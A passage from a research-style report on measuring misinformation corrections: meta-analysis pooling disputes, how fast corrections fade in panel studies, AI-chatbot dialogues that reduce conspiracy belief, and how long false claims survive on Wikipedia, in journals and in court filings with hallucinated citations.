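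The conclusion depends on how Chan and Albarracín combined the experiments. Some measured the correction effect, U − C, and others measured the residual belief, C − N, which the meta-analysis calls misinformation persistence. Chan and Albarracín gave the persistence results a negative sign and pooled them with the correction effects into a "debunking effect". A debunking effect of zero means corrections removed as much false belief as they left. If every experiment had measured both quantities and the two were weighted equally, zero would correspond to a residual share of one half.

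Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that the null result came from inappropriately combining two different quantities. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, made the same objection with an analogy. Someone who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five has lost five pounds and fallen five short of the goal. It would be wrong to average +5 and −5 and conclude that the diet did nothing.

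Several figures circulate for the 2023 meta-analysis, partly because Chan and Albarracín later corrected errors in their data. The preprint of Butler and colleagues' objection, *Corrections are Effective for Science Misinformation*, quotes the original result, while the published version quotes the corrected one. The other differences come from separating the two quantities and from the choice of statistical model.

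| Effect size (d) | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.19 | Debunking effect in the original article, from 205 effect sizes |
| 0.11 | Debunking effect in the corrected article, from 245 effect sizes |
| 0.39 | Correction effect alone, corrected data, Chan and Albarracín's model |
| 0.48 | Correction effect alone, corrected data, Simmons's model |
| −0.34 | Persistence alone with its sign reversed, corrected data, Chan and Albarracín's model |
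| −0.39 | Persistence alone with its sign reversed, corrected data, Simmons's model |

Neither debunking effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, but all four separate estimates are. Simmons's figures are slightly larger because his model allows for several results coming from the same study. He warns against quoting any of these averages as the effect of corrections because the underlying studies differ so much.

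Chan and Albarracín defended the pooling in their reply to Butler and colleagues (2025), *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects, so combining the two effects let the meta-analysis use more of the evidence for its main purpose, studying what makes corrections work better or worse. The two sets of published results also showed signs of bias in opposite directions. One seemed to be missing experiments with weak corrections, and the other seemed to be missing experiments with little persistence. The combined results looked more balanced.

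These are reasonable grounds for analysing the two sets together, but the combined average still does not measure whether corrections work. It depends on how many researchers happened to run each kind of experiment. Simmons calculates that, with the same effects but equal numbers of each kind, the average would have been about 0.055 instead of 0.11. Biases in opposite directions also may not cancel out.

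In a separate response to Simmons, Chan and Albarracín wrote that their result should not be taken to mean that corrections of science claims have no effect, only that they do not fare well against the misinformation. They have good reason not to report the correction effect alone, because a statistically reliable reduction can leave a great deal of false belief in place.

The two sides disagree about how far the result has misled other researchers. Butler and colleagues judged that 18 of 52 citing papers used it as evidence that corrections of science claims have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracín checked the same papers and agreed that only six had done so. Several of the disputed papers had accurately reported a null "debunking effect", a term that many readers would take to mean the effect of a correction.

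An independent reanalysis, *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main findings but found that the null result became statistically significant under other meta-analytic methods.

The estimates suggest that corrections of science claims remove a moderate amount of false belief and leave a similar amount. Dividing persistence by the sum of persistence and correction gives a residual share of about 47% with Chan and Albarracín's figures and 45% with Simmons's. These shares are only rough because most of the experiments measured just one of the two quantities, so the calculation combines results from different claims and different people.

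### Building an indicator from these measures

An indicator of residual belief should report the averages for all three groups before any ratio. Readers can then calculate the correction effect, the residual belief and the residual share, and see which comparison each figure uses. A single score that nets the correction effect against the residual belief would repeat the problem in the 2023 meta-analysis, and could change with the mix of studies.

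Readers can also tell from the averages when a ratio is too unstable to use. Suppose 5% of people would believe a claim anyway, 7% believe it after seeing it, and 6% believe it after a correction. The residual share is 50%. But if the 6% is off by one percentage point, the true share could be 0% or 100%. Studying a claim that persuades few people therefore requires a very large sample or a different measure.

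Studies of real claims often lack at least one group. Researchers may find nobody who hasn't heard a widespread rumour, and they may have good reason not to leave a dangerous falsehood uncorrected. Invented claims solve both problems, since researchers can assign people to groups at random and correct everyone at the end. But, as with the John Carter study, people may not treat a made-up official as they would a real one. Testing a few invented claims alongside real ones would show how much the results differ.

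The indicator should also include matching true claims, tested with the same questions and the same corrections or warnings. If a new label cuts belief in fakes by half and belief in genuine videos by a quarter, the results should include both numbers. Combining them requires assumptions about how common fakes are and how much each kind of error matters, and those assumptions should be stated.

Residual share describes only people who see the correction. If the correction reaches a share r of those exposed, leaves a residual share s among them, and does nothing for the rest, then:

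Share of the claim's effect remaining among everyone exposed = 1 − r(1 − s)

If a correction reaches 40% of people and the residual share is 37%, about 75% of the effect remains. Reducing the residual share to zero would still leave 60%, because most people would never see the correction. The true figure could be higher than 75%, since laboratory warnings are hard to miss. Spearing and colleagues showed theirs alone on the screen for at least five seconds.

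## How long a correction lasts

Researchers usually ask people what they believe straight after correcting them. That single measurement overstates recovery if beliefs later drift back towards their level before the correction, which psychologists call belief regression. They measure it with panel studies, which question the same people on two or more dates.

### Calculating how much of the effect survives

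Let U(t) and C(t) be the average belief in the uncorrected and corrected groups, as before, but now measured at time t. Then:

- Effect of the correction at time t: D(t) = U(t) − C(t)
- Surviving share: S(t) = D(t) / D(0)
- Half-life of the correction = the time until S(t) falls to 1/2

Suppose participants rate an invented claim from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true).

| Group | Straight after | Two weeks later |
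|---|---|---|
| Never saw the claim | 35 | 35 |
| Saw the claim only | 60 | 56 |
| Saw the claim and the correction | 40 | 48 |
| Effect of the correction | 20 | 8 |

The surviving share is 8/20, or 40%. Over the same two weeks, the residual share (the false belief still left) rises from 20% to 62%. A study that stopped after the first measurement would report that the correction had removed four fifths of the false belief.

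Both groups have to answer on both dates. Someone who compared the corrected group's 48 with the original 60 would credit the correction with 12 points and a surviving share of 60%, which is too much because the uncorrected group's belief had also fallen. Belief changes in real uncorrected groups too. Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) found in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* that uncorrected false headlines seemed slightly more accurate to people a week later, possibly because people had seen the headlines before.

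Estimating a half-life requires measurements on more than two dates. If the effect shrinks by a constant proportion each day and 40% remains after 14 days, the half-life is about 10.6 days. But the two measurements would be the same if the effect had dropped to 40% in the first three days and then held steady.

Researchers can also easily miscalculate how much of a correction's effect survives. An article on eight panel experiments during the 2020 US election, with more than 17,000 participants, reported that 66% of the effect of fact-checks survived for one week and 50% for more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lowers these figures to 48.9% and 34.3%. The original percentages came from an earlier version of the analysis, and some of the later models used answers from the wrong survey.

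Based on the corrected one-week figure, the average half-life is just under a week. The later figure has a 95% confidence interval from −7% to 76%, so it is compatible with no remaining effect. The later figure also describes individual corrections poorly. Of the six claims the researchers followed for more than two weeks, only one, about Donald Trump's reaction to the separation of migrant children from their parents, still showed a detectable effect, and that effect had barely shrunk.

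### Fact-checks and reminders over two weeks

*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) reports two panel experiments with 6,983 people. Fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but the effects largely faded within two weeks.

In the first experiment in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Extend the power of a fact-check with accuracy prompts*, American adults rated real claims about politicians such as Adam Schiff and Nikki Haley. Some of the claims were true and some false, and the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already checked them. Participants rated the claims straight after the fact-checks and again two weeks later. The second experiment used two misleading claims, that Trump planned to cut Medicare and that Kamala Harris wanted to defund the police.

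In the second experiment, the researchers assigned participants different delays before the follow-up survey as part of the treatment. This let them attribute a difference between day 5 and day 12 to time. If participants had chosen their own delay, the difference could have reflected who answered on each day, since people who answer promptly may differ from those who answer late.

According to the Harvard summary, the effect weakened after about five to seven days. Yonsei University's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026) describes a decline that begins almost at once. The two accounts are compatible if the decline is gradual and becomes obvious only towards the end of the first week.

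Some participants also received accuracy reminders, which asked them to keep considering whether the claims were accurate but didn't repeat the full fact-check. These participants were more likely to retain the correction for up to two weeks. Chae and colleagues think the correction was no longer at the front of people's minds. The result supports this explanation, because a reminder with little new information could hardly have helped people who had forgotten the correction entirely.

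Reminders make it harder to measure the effect of a single fact-check, because they add further contact with the participant. They might also make people doubt accurate claims, as the generic deepfake warning made people doubt the genuine video in Clark and Lewandowsky's study.

### Why some effects vanish and others last

In 2020 researchers showed Americans and Britons articles debunking four COVID-19 myths, including that antibiotics cure the disease and that China built the virus as a weapon. Belief in the myths fell immediately in both countries. But at the next survey, about a month later in the United States and two months later in Britain, people who had read the articles believed the myths about as much as people who had not. Showing the articles a second time lowered belief again, but no more than the first showing did.

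Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, reached a more hopeful result in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Working with local fact-checking organisations in September and October 2020, they tested 22 fact-checks on randomly assigned participants. Most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later, with little variation between countries.

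Part of the disagreement comes from when the effect was measured, whether after two weeks or after one or two months. An effect with a half-life of ten days would be down to about 38% of its original strength after two weeks and 12% after a month. Whether an effect is detectable also depends on sample size. An effect that has lost two thirds of its strength may still be detectable in a survey of 5,000 people but not in one of 500, so studies should report the share of the effect that remains, with its confidence interval, as well as whether the effect is significant.

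How long a correction lasts also depends on its subject. In 2020 people heard about COVID-19 every day, and much of what they heard competed with the four articles. In *Combatting rumors around the French election*, Fazio, Hong and Pillai (2023) tested articles debunking rumours from France's 2017 presidential campaign, such as one that Emmanuel Macron had worn an earpiece in a debate. Belief in the rumours was still lower a week later in both American and French samples, but the articles worked much better on the Americans, who knew little about the election and had no side in it.

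Corrections can last even when political feeling is strong. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports large effects among Republicans, including the most politically engaged, that persisted two weeks later. The follow-up came after the 2024 election, which the Republican candidate won. That result may also have raised confidence among people who had not seen the information, which is another reason to survey a control group on the same date as the people who had.

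### Forgetting, repetition and renewed exposure

Beliefs can drift back for at least three reasons, and a falling surviving share looks the same in each case.

| Cause | How belief returns | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | People no longer remember that someone corrected the claim | At each follow-up, ask whether they remember a correction |
| Repetition | The claim feels familiar, and familiar claims seem truer | Vary how often people see the claim, and do the same with uncorrected claims |
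| Renewed exposure | People meet the claim again as news or as somebody's argument | Record what they see between surveys, or randomly assign some of them to see it again |

Wahlheim and colleagues have the best evidence on forgetting. Participants rated the accuracy of true and false headlines on a four-point scale, saw corrections to some of the false ones, and rated the headlines again immediately. One experiment, with 351 people, repeated the questions after a week, and the other, with 369, repeated them after a month. Some corrections repeated the false detail with a label, some gave only the true detail, and some gave the false detail followed by the true one.

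Belief in the false headlines rose again after all three kinds of correction, but even after a month it stayed below belief in uncorrected headlines. The combined format, which gave both the false and the true detail, lasted best. Immediately after the corrections, repeating the false detail alone worked about as well as the combined format and better than giving the true detail alone. A month later, it worked no better than the true detail alone. An immediate test would therefore not have shown the combined format's advantage over repeating the false detail alone. Part of that advantage may come from reading time, because people saw the two details for 16 seconds in total and a single detail for eight.

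At each test, participants also said whether the headline had been corrected. Belief in the headline stayed low when they confidently recognised the correction at both tests. When they recognised it at first but not a month later, belief returned to about its original level. This is consistent with forgetting the correction causing belief to return, but it is a correlation, and people may also fail to remember corrections they never accepted.

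In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) found that the timing of a correction affects how well it lasts. They showed 2,683 people "true" and "false" tags before, during or after each headline. A week later, those who had seen the tags after the headlines were best at telling true headlines from false ones. The effect of a label displayed with a post may therefore fade sooner than that of a correction that follows it.

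Researchers can study renewed exposure by supplying it themselves. In *One Dose Is Not Enough*, Craig and Vijaykumar (2023) asked 468 British adults to rate ten COVID-19 myths, such as that garlic cures the disease. The participants rated the myths again after looking at ten World Health Organization infographics that debunked them, and a third time after reading ten WhatsApp-style messages, five repeating a myth and five correcting one.

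The infographics lowered belief in the myths. Part of that benefit disappeared for the five myths that the messages repeated. For the other five, the benefit remained, but the second correction did not add to it. This all happened in one session, with five minutes for each set of materials, so long-term forgetting cannot explain the loss. Outside the laboratory, a friend, a news feed or a chatbot that still gives the old answer could repeat a myth.

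Craig and Vijaykumar conclude that further corrective information can maintain the effect. Their design cannot show that the second correction was necessary, because every myth received either a repetition or another correction. A third set of myths with no further message would have shown whether the first correction could last those few minutes on its own.

### Conversations with AI as corrections

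Unlike a published fact-check, a chatbot can respond to a person's own reasons for believing something. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo over three rounds. The model offered evidence against the theory, tailored to what each person had written. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

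The journal Science later published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the authors had found inconsistencies in how they applied their screening criteria. They told Science that a reanalysis upheld the findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 still show a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months.

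The evidence for durability comes only from the first of the two studies, which had follow-ups at ten days and two months. In the corrected data, that study had 748 participants after screening and before any dropout, just over a third of the total. The effect is also modest, since even a correction that lasts removes only a fifth of someone's belief.

Later experiments also found an initial reduction in belief on other subjects. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) used the same method with a different model and 1,224 people. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues) applied it to false beliefs about stolen elections. Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-wrote both, so a long follow-up by an unconnected team would be more informative than another experiment from the same group. *Reducing belief in conspiracy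 theories as they unfold using large language models* tested the method in a harder setting, with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump, when much of the evidence was still coming in.

It isn't clear why the effects of these conversations should last longer than those of fact-checks. The conversations take more time and attention, and they answer objections that an article would miss. Evidence seems essential, because the effect disappeared in a later experiment when the model tried to persuade people without it. The difference may also come from the participants, since believers in long-standing conspiracy theories differ from people who have just read a misleading claim about Medicare. A fair comparison would assign people at random to a conversation or an article about the same claim, then question both groups on the same dates.

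A conversation can correct one belief without making the person any better at spotting the next falsehood. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month. In each of three phases, participants judged whether news headlines with images were real or AI-generated, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% on average while they used it, but in week 4 their accuracy on the new items they judged alone was 15.3% lower than at the start.

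The fall may be a sign of dependence on AI, as Rani and colleagues interpret it, but a loss of skill should also have lowered accuracy before the chatbot joined in, and that did not change significantly over the month. All the participants used the chatbot, so boredom or harder items could also explain the fall. There is stronger evidence that people learned no lasting skill than that they lost one. The 21% gain is probably higher than people would get in ordinary use, because the researchers removed six of their 55 items after the chatbot misclassified them.

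### When to measure, and who is left to answer

Researchers should measure recovery immediately after the correction and again at about three days, one week, two weeks, one month and two months. The early readings cover the period when ordinary fact-checks lose most of their effect. The one- and two-month readings are needed to tell whether a correction's effect has levelled off or is still fading, and to test the claim that the effects of AI conversations last longer.

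Asking everyone on all six dates could make the correction last longer, because the questions can act as reminders. Fazio and colleagues found that people who practised recalling a fact-check forgot less of it over the following week. It is better to assign people at random to different delays and have some skip the immediate survey. With enough participants, researchers could cover the twelve dates that Todman and colleagues recommend for a recovery curve without questioning anyone more than twice.

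More participants also drop out when the delay is longer. In Wahlheim and colleagues' experiments, 18 of roughly 400 eligible participants did not return after a week, and 57 of roughly 460 did not return after a month. Dropout makes the estimate less precise, and it biases the estimate if the people who leave responded differently to the correction from those who stay.

Suppose 1,000 people see a correction to a claim they would all otherwise rate at 60. Half accept it and lower their rating by 40 points, but only 20 points of that drop remain after two weeks. The other half ignore it. The average effect falls from 20 points to 10, so the true surviving share is 50%. Now suppose everyone who accepted the correction answers the second survey, but only half of those who ignored it do. The average effect among the 750 who return is 13.3 points, and dividing it by the original 20 gives a surviving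 share of 67%.

Using only the 750 returners for both dates gives the right share in this case, but it inflates the initial effect from 20 points to 26.7. Equal dropout in the corrected and uncorrected groups is reassuring but doesn't rule out bias, because people may leave the two groups for different reasons. Researchers should still report dropout for each group, as Hopkins and colleagues do, and can also calculate a cautious figure by assuming the correction had no remaining effect on anyone who left. Here that brings the average effect back to 10 points and the surviving share to 50%.

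## False claims that persist in reference works, journals and court records

People can forget a false claim, but a document keeps it until somebody changes the text. Persistence in documents has three measures:

- Survival time = the time from a false text's first appearance in a document until someone removes it or adds a warning
- Descendants = the number of later documents that copy or cite it
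- Corrected share = the share of those descendants that carry the correction

The three measures can differ widely for the same falsehood. The invented Jarre quotation never lasted much more than a day on Wikipedia, yet it had dozens of descendants. Shi and colleagues followed Wikipedia citations of retracted papers and found that 64% were corrected, but the median correction took almost four years.

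Deleting the original false claim leaves its copies in place, and those can be copied again. Suppose 40 copies remain after the deletion, each uncorrected copy leads to 0.3 new ones a year, and editors correct 20% of the uncorrected copies a year. The number of uncorrected copies then grows by 10% a year, from 40 to about 78 in seven years.

Printed copies are harder still to correct. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) describes the case of Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Aboriginal god with a Wikipedia article. Wikipedia editors exposed the hoax in March 2015, but by then the name had inspired a character in a science fiction book, and at least one nonfiction book had listed the god as real.

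A text that repeats a falsehood can later be cited to restore it in the original source. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) cites cases from 2009 or earlier in which the press repeated fabrications from Wikipedia, and the press reports were then used in Wikipedia as "verified" sources. A week after editors deleted the unsourced Jarre quotation, anyone restoring it could have cited several newspapers.

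### Hoaxes on Wikipedia

Wikipedia stores every version of an article with the time of each edit. A researcher can therefore find the first version that contains a false sentence and the first later version without it, and calculate exactly how long the sentence survived. Software can do this for thousands of edits. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026), a study of new editors, took 16,381 edits that Wikipedia had tagged as reverted and matched 98.6% of them to the edits that undid them.

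A revert isn't always a correction, though. The newcomers themselves undid 1,375 of the 12,666 edits in that study that were reverted within 48 hours, mostly to remove small mistakes and tests. Counting these as errors caught by other editors would overstate how vigilant Wikipedia's editors are.

Deleted articles are the main gap in this public history. Kumar and colleagues, who studied hoaxes, could see most of the deleted pages only under a non-disclosure agreement, according to Stanford SNAP's *Wikipedia hoaxes*. They could publish only a smaller set of hoaxes still available on other websites.

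Kumar and colleagues' full set contained 21,218 English Wikipedia articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. Since November 2007, experienced editors have checked new articles in a process called patrol. The researchers measured how long hoaxes survived from patrol to flagging.

| Time since patrol | Share of hoaxes flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
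| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | about 99% |

Editors caught most of the 90% during patrol, so their survival time was close to zero by definition. Readers could see a hoax for somewhat longer than the table implies, because it was online before patrol and stayed there until deletion. Editors patrolled 80% of new articles within an hour and deleted 88% of the hoaxes within a day of flagging them.

A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. The odds of further survival kept rising with age. Editors remove the obvious hoaxes first, which leaves a growing proportion of subtle and obscure ones, so the odds could rise even if no individual hoax became harder to detect.

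The long-lived hoaxes also did most of the damage. Among the 1,175 that survived at least a week, the median hoax had three views a day, but 24 received more than 10,000 views each. In server logs covering five months, readers followed an average of 1.1 different links from elsewhere to each hoax, and 7% of hoaxes had five or more such links. These counts underestimate how many other texts drew on each hoax, since a writer can copy a hoax without linking to it.

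Hoaxes survived partly because they looked like real articles. Kumar and colleagues showed people pairs of articles, one real and one a hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to suspect short, plainly formatted articles, but the hoaxes that fooled them most often were about 2.7 times as long as those they spotted easily. Chatbots can produce long, well-formatted text in seconds, so length and formatting are probably even less useful cues now.

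The study covers articles about things that don't exist. It leaves out false statements in otherwise accurate articles, because Wikipedia had no way to tag a single fact as a hoax. Such errors are a large part of the problem with AI-written text.

### AI-written articles

Estimates of AI-written text in Wikipedia depend on what researchers count. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran newly created articles through two detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of articles written before GPT-3.5. The detectors flagged more than 5% of new English articles. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimates an effect of about 1% in certain categories of articles. The two figures are compatible because new articles are a small part of the encyclopedia.

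Editors also tag pages they suspect of containing AI-generated text. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) counted 11,882 "AI-generated" tags on 11,780 pages between October 2024 and September 2026. Editors gave a reason for only about half of the tags. The tags show what editors noticed, which may be quite different from the AI-generated text actually present.

An audit by Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains new Wikipedia editors, gives a rough idea of survival time, which none of these counts provides. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that staff used the AI detector Pangram to check 3,078 articles created through the organisation's programmes since 2022, and it flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month in summer 2025 checking the flagged articles against their sources. By then, any flagged article from 2023 had been online for at least a year and a half.

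Only 7% of the flagged articles cited sources that didn't exist. More than two thirds failed verification, meaning that the article cited a real, relevant source that did not contain the information. That information may still be true, so the survival time of unverifiable text is not the same as the survival time of false text. Researchers need to state which they are measuring.

These results suggest that Wikipedia's rule for quickly deleting AI-written articles will miss many of the bad ones, because a false sentence with a plausible source doesn't trigger it. According to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, administrators can skip the usual week-long discussion if an article contains leftover chatbot phrases, such as an offer of "your Wikipedia article", or if its citations are invented or plainly unrelated, such as beetle research in an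 article on computer science.

Later rules are broader. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that Wikipedia editors banned AI-generated text from new and existing articles in March 2026. Another guideline, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, lets editors undo a series of edits without reviewing each one if the person who made them has a history of AI use. If that person is the only significant author of an article, editors can propose it for deletion, and an administrator can delete it after five days if nobody objects. Anyone may restore the text, but must first check it against its sources.

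Editors can now remove text because a chatbot probably wrote it, without showing that any of it is false. Survival times should fall as a result, but a researcher who treated every removal as a corrected falsehood would overstate both the number of errors and the speed of their correction.

Removal isn't always final either. Wiki Education proposed deleting several articles whose content a chatbot had entirely made up, but other editors cancelled the proposals. Its staff also found new drafts that contained AI-written passages copied from existing Wikipedia articles. Translation can carry errors into other language editions. The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's community newspaper, asked how the editions could coordinate after one found a hoax, and whether English Wikipedia still had hoaxes that others had deleted.

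### Retractions and invented references

A journal corrects a seriously flawed paper by retracting it, which normally leaves the paper online with a notice. The survival time runs from publication to retraction. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* and its other recent reports give dates for several papers with invented references. The Journal of Further and Higher Education published an editorial in May 2026. At least nine of its 31 references were to nonexistent articles or listed the wrong journal or authors. The publisher retracted it on 12 November, about six months later. The Journal of Medical Ethics took about eight months to retract a high school student's paper with nonexistent references. Two cases can't establish a typical delay, and this sample leaves out papers that nobody has retracted.

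Much of the delay can come after someone has noticed the problem. In April 2026 a psychology journal published a paper on how using AI affects people's confidence in their work. Critics posted objections soon afterwards, but the journal was still investigating in June. It eventually retracted the paper after the author refused to share the data. Researchers who record only the publication and retraction dates cannot distinguish slow detection from slow investigation.

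Papers can be cited many times before they are retracted. Other publications had cited a May 2025 paper claiming large benefits from ChatGPT for students hundreds of times before the journal retracted it, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. Shi and colleagues found that retraction does not stop new citations on Wikipedia, and chatbots also repeat claims from retracted papers, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

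An invented reference is harder to trace than a retracted paper. A journal can put a notice on a real paper, where anyone following a citation may see it. A paper that never existed has no page for a notice, so each article that cites it needs its own correction.

Invented references are becoming more common. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two largest counts. Topaz and colleagues examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Zhao and colleagues, who studied four collections of papers, estimated that 146,932 hallucinated references appeared in 2025.

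The two totals differ by more than the number of papers can explain. Topaz and colleagues' count is about one fabrication per 31,000 references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is at least one per 755, even if all 111 million references they examined came from 2025. The studies covered different fields and probably required different amounts of evidence to call a reference invented. Both found a clear increase from 2024, which is better established than either total.

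Smaller studies show how much the standard of evidence matters. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked 464 suspicious references in computing education papers by hand and could confirm only 30 as fabricated. At SIGCSE TS, the one conference it could compare across both years, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. Both studies count contamination. To measure recovery, someone would have to recheck the same papers later and record which references the publishers had fixed.

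### Errors that a machine can check

One correction in mathematics came much faster. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the resulting construction. OpenAI attached a notice explaining the gap to each, and revised 14 more manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify dependencies.

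Readers can trace the error through all three papers because mathematicians state what each result depends on. Ordinary citations are less informative, since a list of citing papers doesn't show whether each one cited a retracted study as the basis for its whole argument, as background, or as an example of bad research.

The quick withdrawal does not show that claims a machine can check are corrected faster. It could also have happened because many mathematicians were reading the manuscripts at once, and because OpenAI controlled the files and could act without a journal's investigation. A proof written in a formal language lets a program verify every step, so it would expose a sign error before anyone published the result, but preventing errors is different from recovering from them. Three withdrawals in a day also provide no evidence about errors that take longer to find. The mathematician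 Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expected more.

References are a useful comparison because software can often check in seconds whether a cited article exists. Even so, the education journal took six months to retract its editorial. A check speeds up recovery only if someone runs it and someone with authority acts on the result. A fairer test would track errors that are easy to check, such as invented references, and errors that are harder to check, such as misread sources, in the same journals and compare the time from publication to correction.

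### Invented citations in court

Lawyers cite earlier rulings to support their arguments, and chatbots sometimes invent such rulings. The first prominent case was Mata v. Avianca, in which two New York lawyers cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the court and the opposing side challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on 22 June 2023.

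The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the main public list of legal decisions involving AI hallucinations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the list had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. In each case, a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. He adds that the list does not cover fake citations more broadly, so a false citation that nobody challenged has no entry.

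The number of cases depends heavily on the definition. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker of British cases reached 100 in October 2026, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales that year. Some of those didn't involve citations, including one in which a police officer had used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement.

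Charlotin's list has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI tools. That may be right, but recent quarters are also the least complete. Vaquill, a legal data company, found 2,184 cases on the list as of 10 October. If the later figures all come from the same date, Charlotin added 150 cases in about six weeks, and at least 33 of them were decisions from before October, so the counts for earlier quarters were still growing.

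The list does not directly show how long false citations survived. Vaquill describes the list's columns, which include the court, the decision date, the type of party, the AI tool and the outcome. There is no column for the filing date. But each entry points to a source, so a researcher could look up the case file and record when the false citation was filed, when someone first challenged it, and when the court ruled on it. In Mata the challenge came before the ruling, so the time from filing to ruling would overstate the time to discovery.

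Removing a fake citation may also leave the false claim in place. In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, a case in Oregon, lawyers deleted invented cases from a filing but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly established. In December 2025 the court found that this did not correct the filing and called it a cover-up. Software that searched the revised filing only for the fake case names would have counted it as fully recovered.

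False citations are most serious when a judge adopts them in an order, because the order decides someone's rights and other lawyers may rely on it. In Shahid v. Esaam, a Georgia divorce case, a trial court's order relied on two cases that did not exist. The state's Court of Appeals vacated the order in June 2025. Charlotin's list also includes a few entries that name a judge as the party using AI.

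Courts also repeat invented citations to expose them. The ruling in Mata v. Avianca names several of the fake cases, so a count of those names in legal databases includes the correction as another copy of the error. Researchers have to separate documents that rely on a false citation from those that warn about it.

### Who can correct the record

The three kinds of record differ in what outsiders can see and in who can make changes.

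| | Wikipedia | Journals | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness of history | Every version is public, except those of deleted articles | Readers usually see the published version and any notices | Access varies by country; US records are among the most accessible |
| Authority to correct | Any editor can change text; administrators delete articles | Editors and publishers | Judges and higher courts; parties can correct their own filings |
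| Links from a correction to copies | None to copies on other sites | A notice on the retracted paper, but usually none on papers that cite it | A ruling in the same case, but no notice in other cases that use the same invented citation |

Wikipedia corrects errors quickly largely because almost anyone can edit it, but this also allows a falsehood to return. Retractions and court rulings take longer and are harder to reverse. Wikipedia, journals and courts all lack a reliable way to notify everyone who copied an error, so faster correction at the source would shorten survival times but do little to raise the corrected share.

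Readers of Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, can suggest changes but cannot make them, even when they have evidence that an article is wrong. An AI model decides whether to accept each suggestion (Lawfare, 2026). Each article has a public log of suggestions and decisions, so outsiders could time its corrections.

### Estimating errors that nobody has found

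Undiscovered errors have no recorded lifetime, which biases the figures for all three kinds of record. Kumar and colleagues ran a hoax-detecting program over Wikipedia's entire history and found an article about an invented popcorn entrepreneur, Steve Moertel, that had survived for six years and 11 months. Their survival figures cover only hoaxes that editors had caught, of which 212, or about 1%, had lasted more than a year. If 1,000 undetected hoaxes had also lasted that long, the true share would be 5.5%.

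A random audit can find some of these missed errors. Researchers pick documents at random and check every claim or citation in them. On Wikipedia, they can then use the edit history to see how long each error has been there.

An audit is more likely to catch an error that lasts a long time, so the ages of errors found this way need careful interpretation. Suppose ten errors enter an encyclopedia every day, of which nine last one day and one lasts 100 days. On any given day, the encyclopedia contains nine short-lived errors and 100 long-lived ones. An audit would find that 92% of the errors were long-lived, although only 10% of the errors that entered were long-lived.

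If errors enter and leave at a steady rate, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average lifetime:

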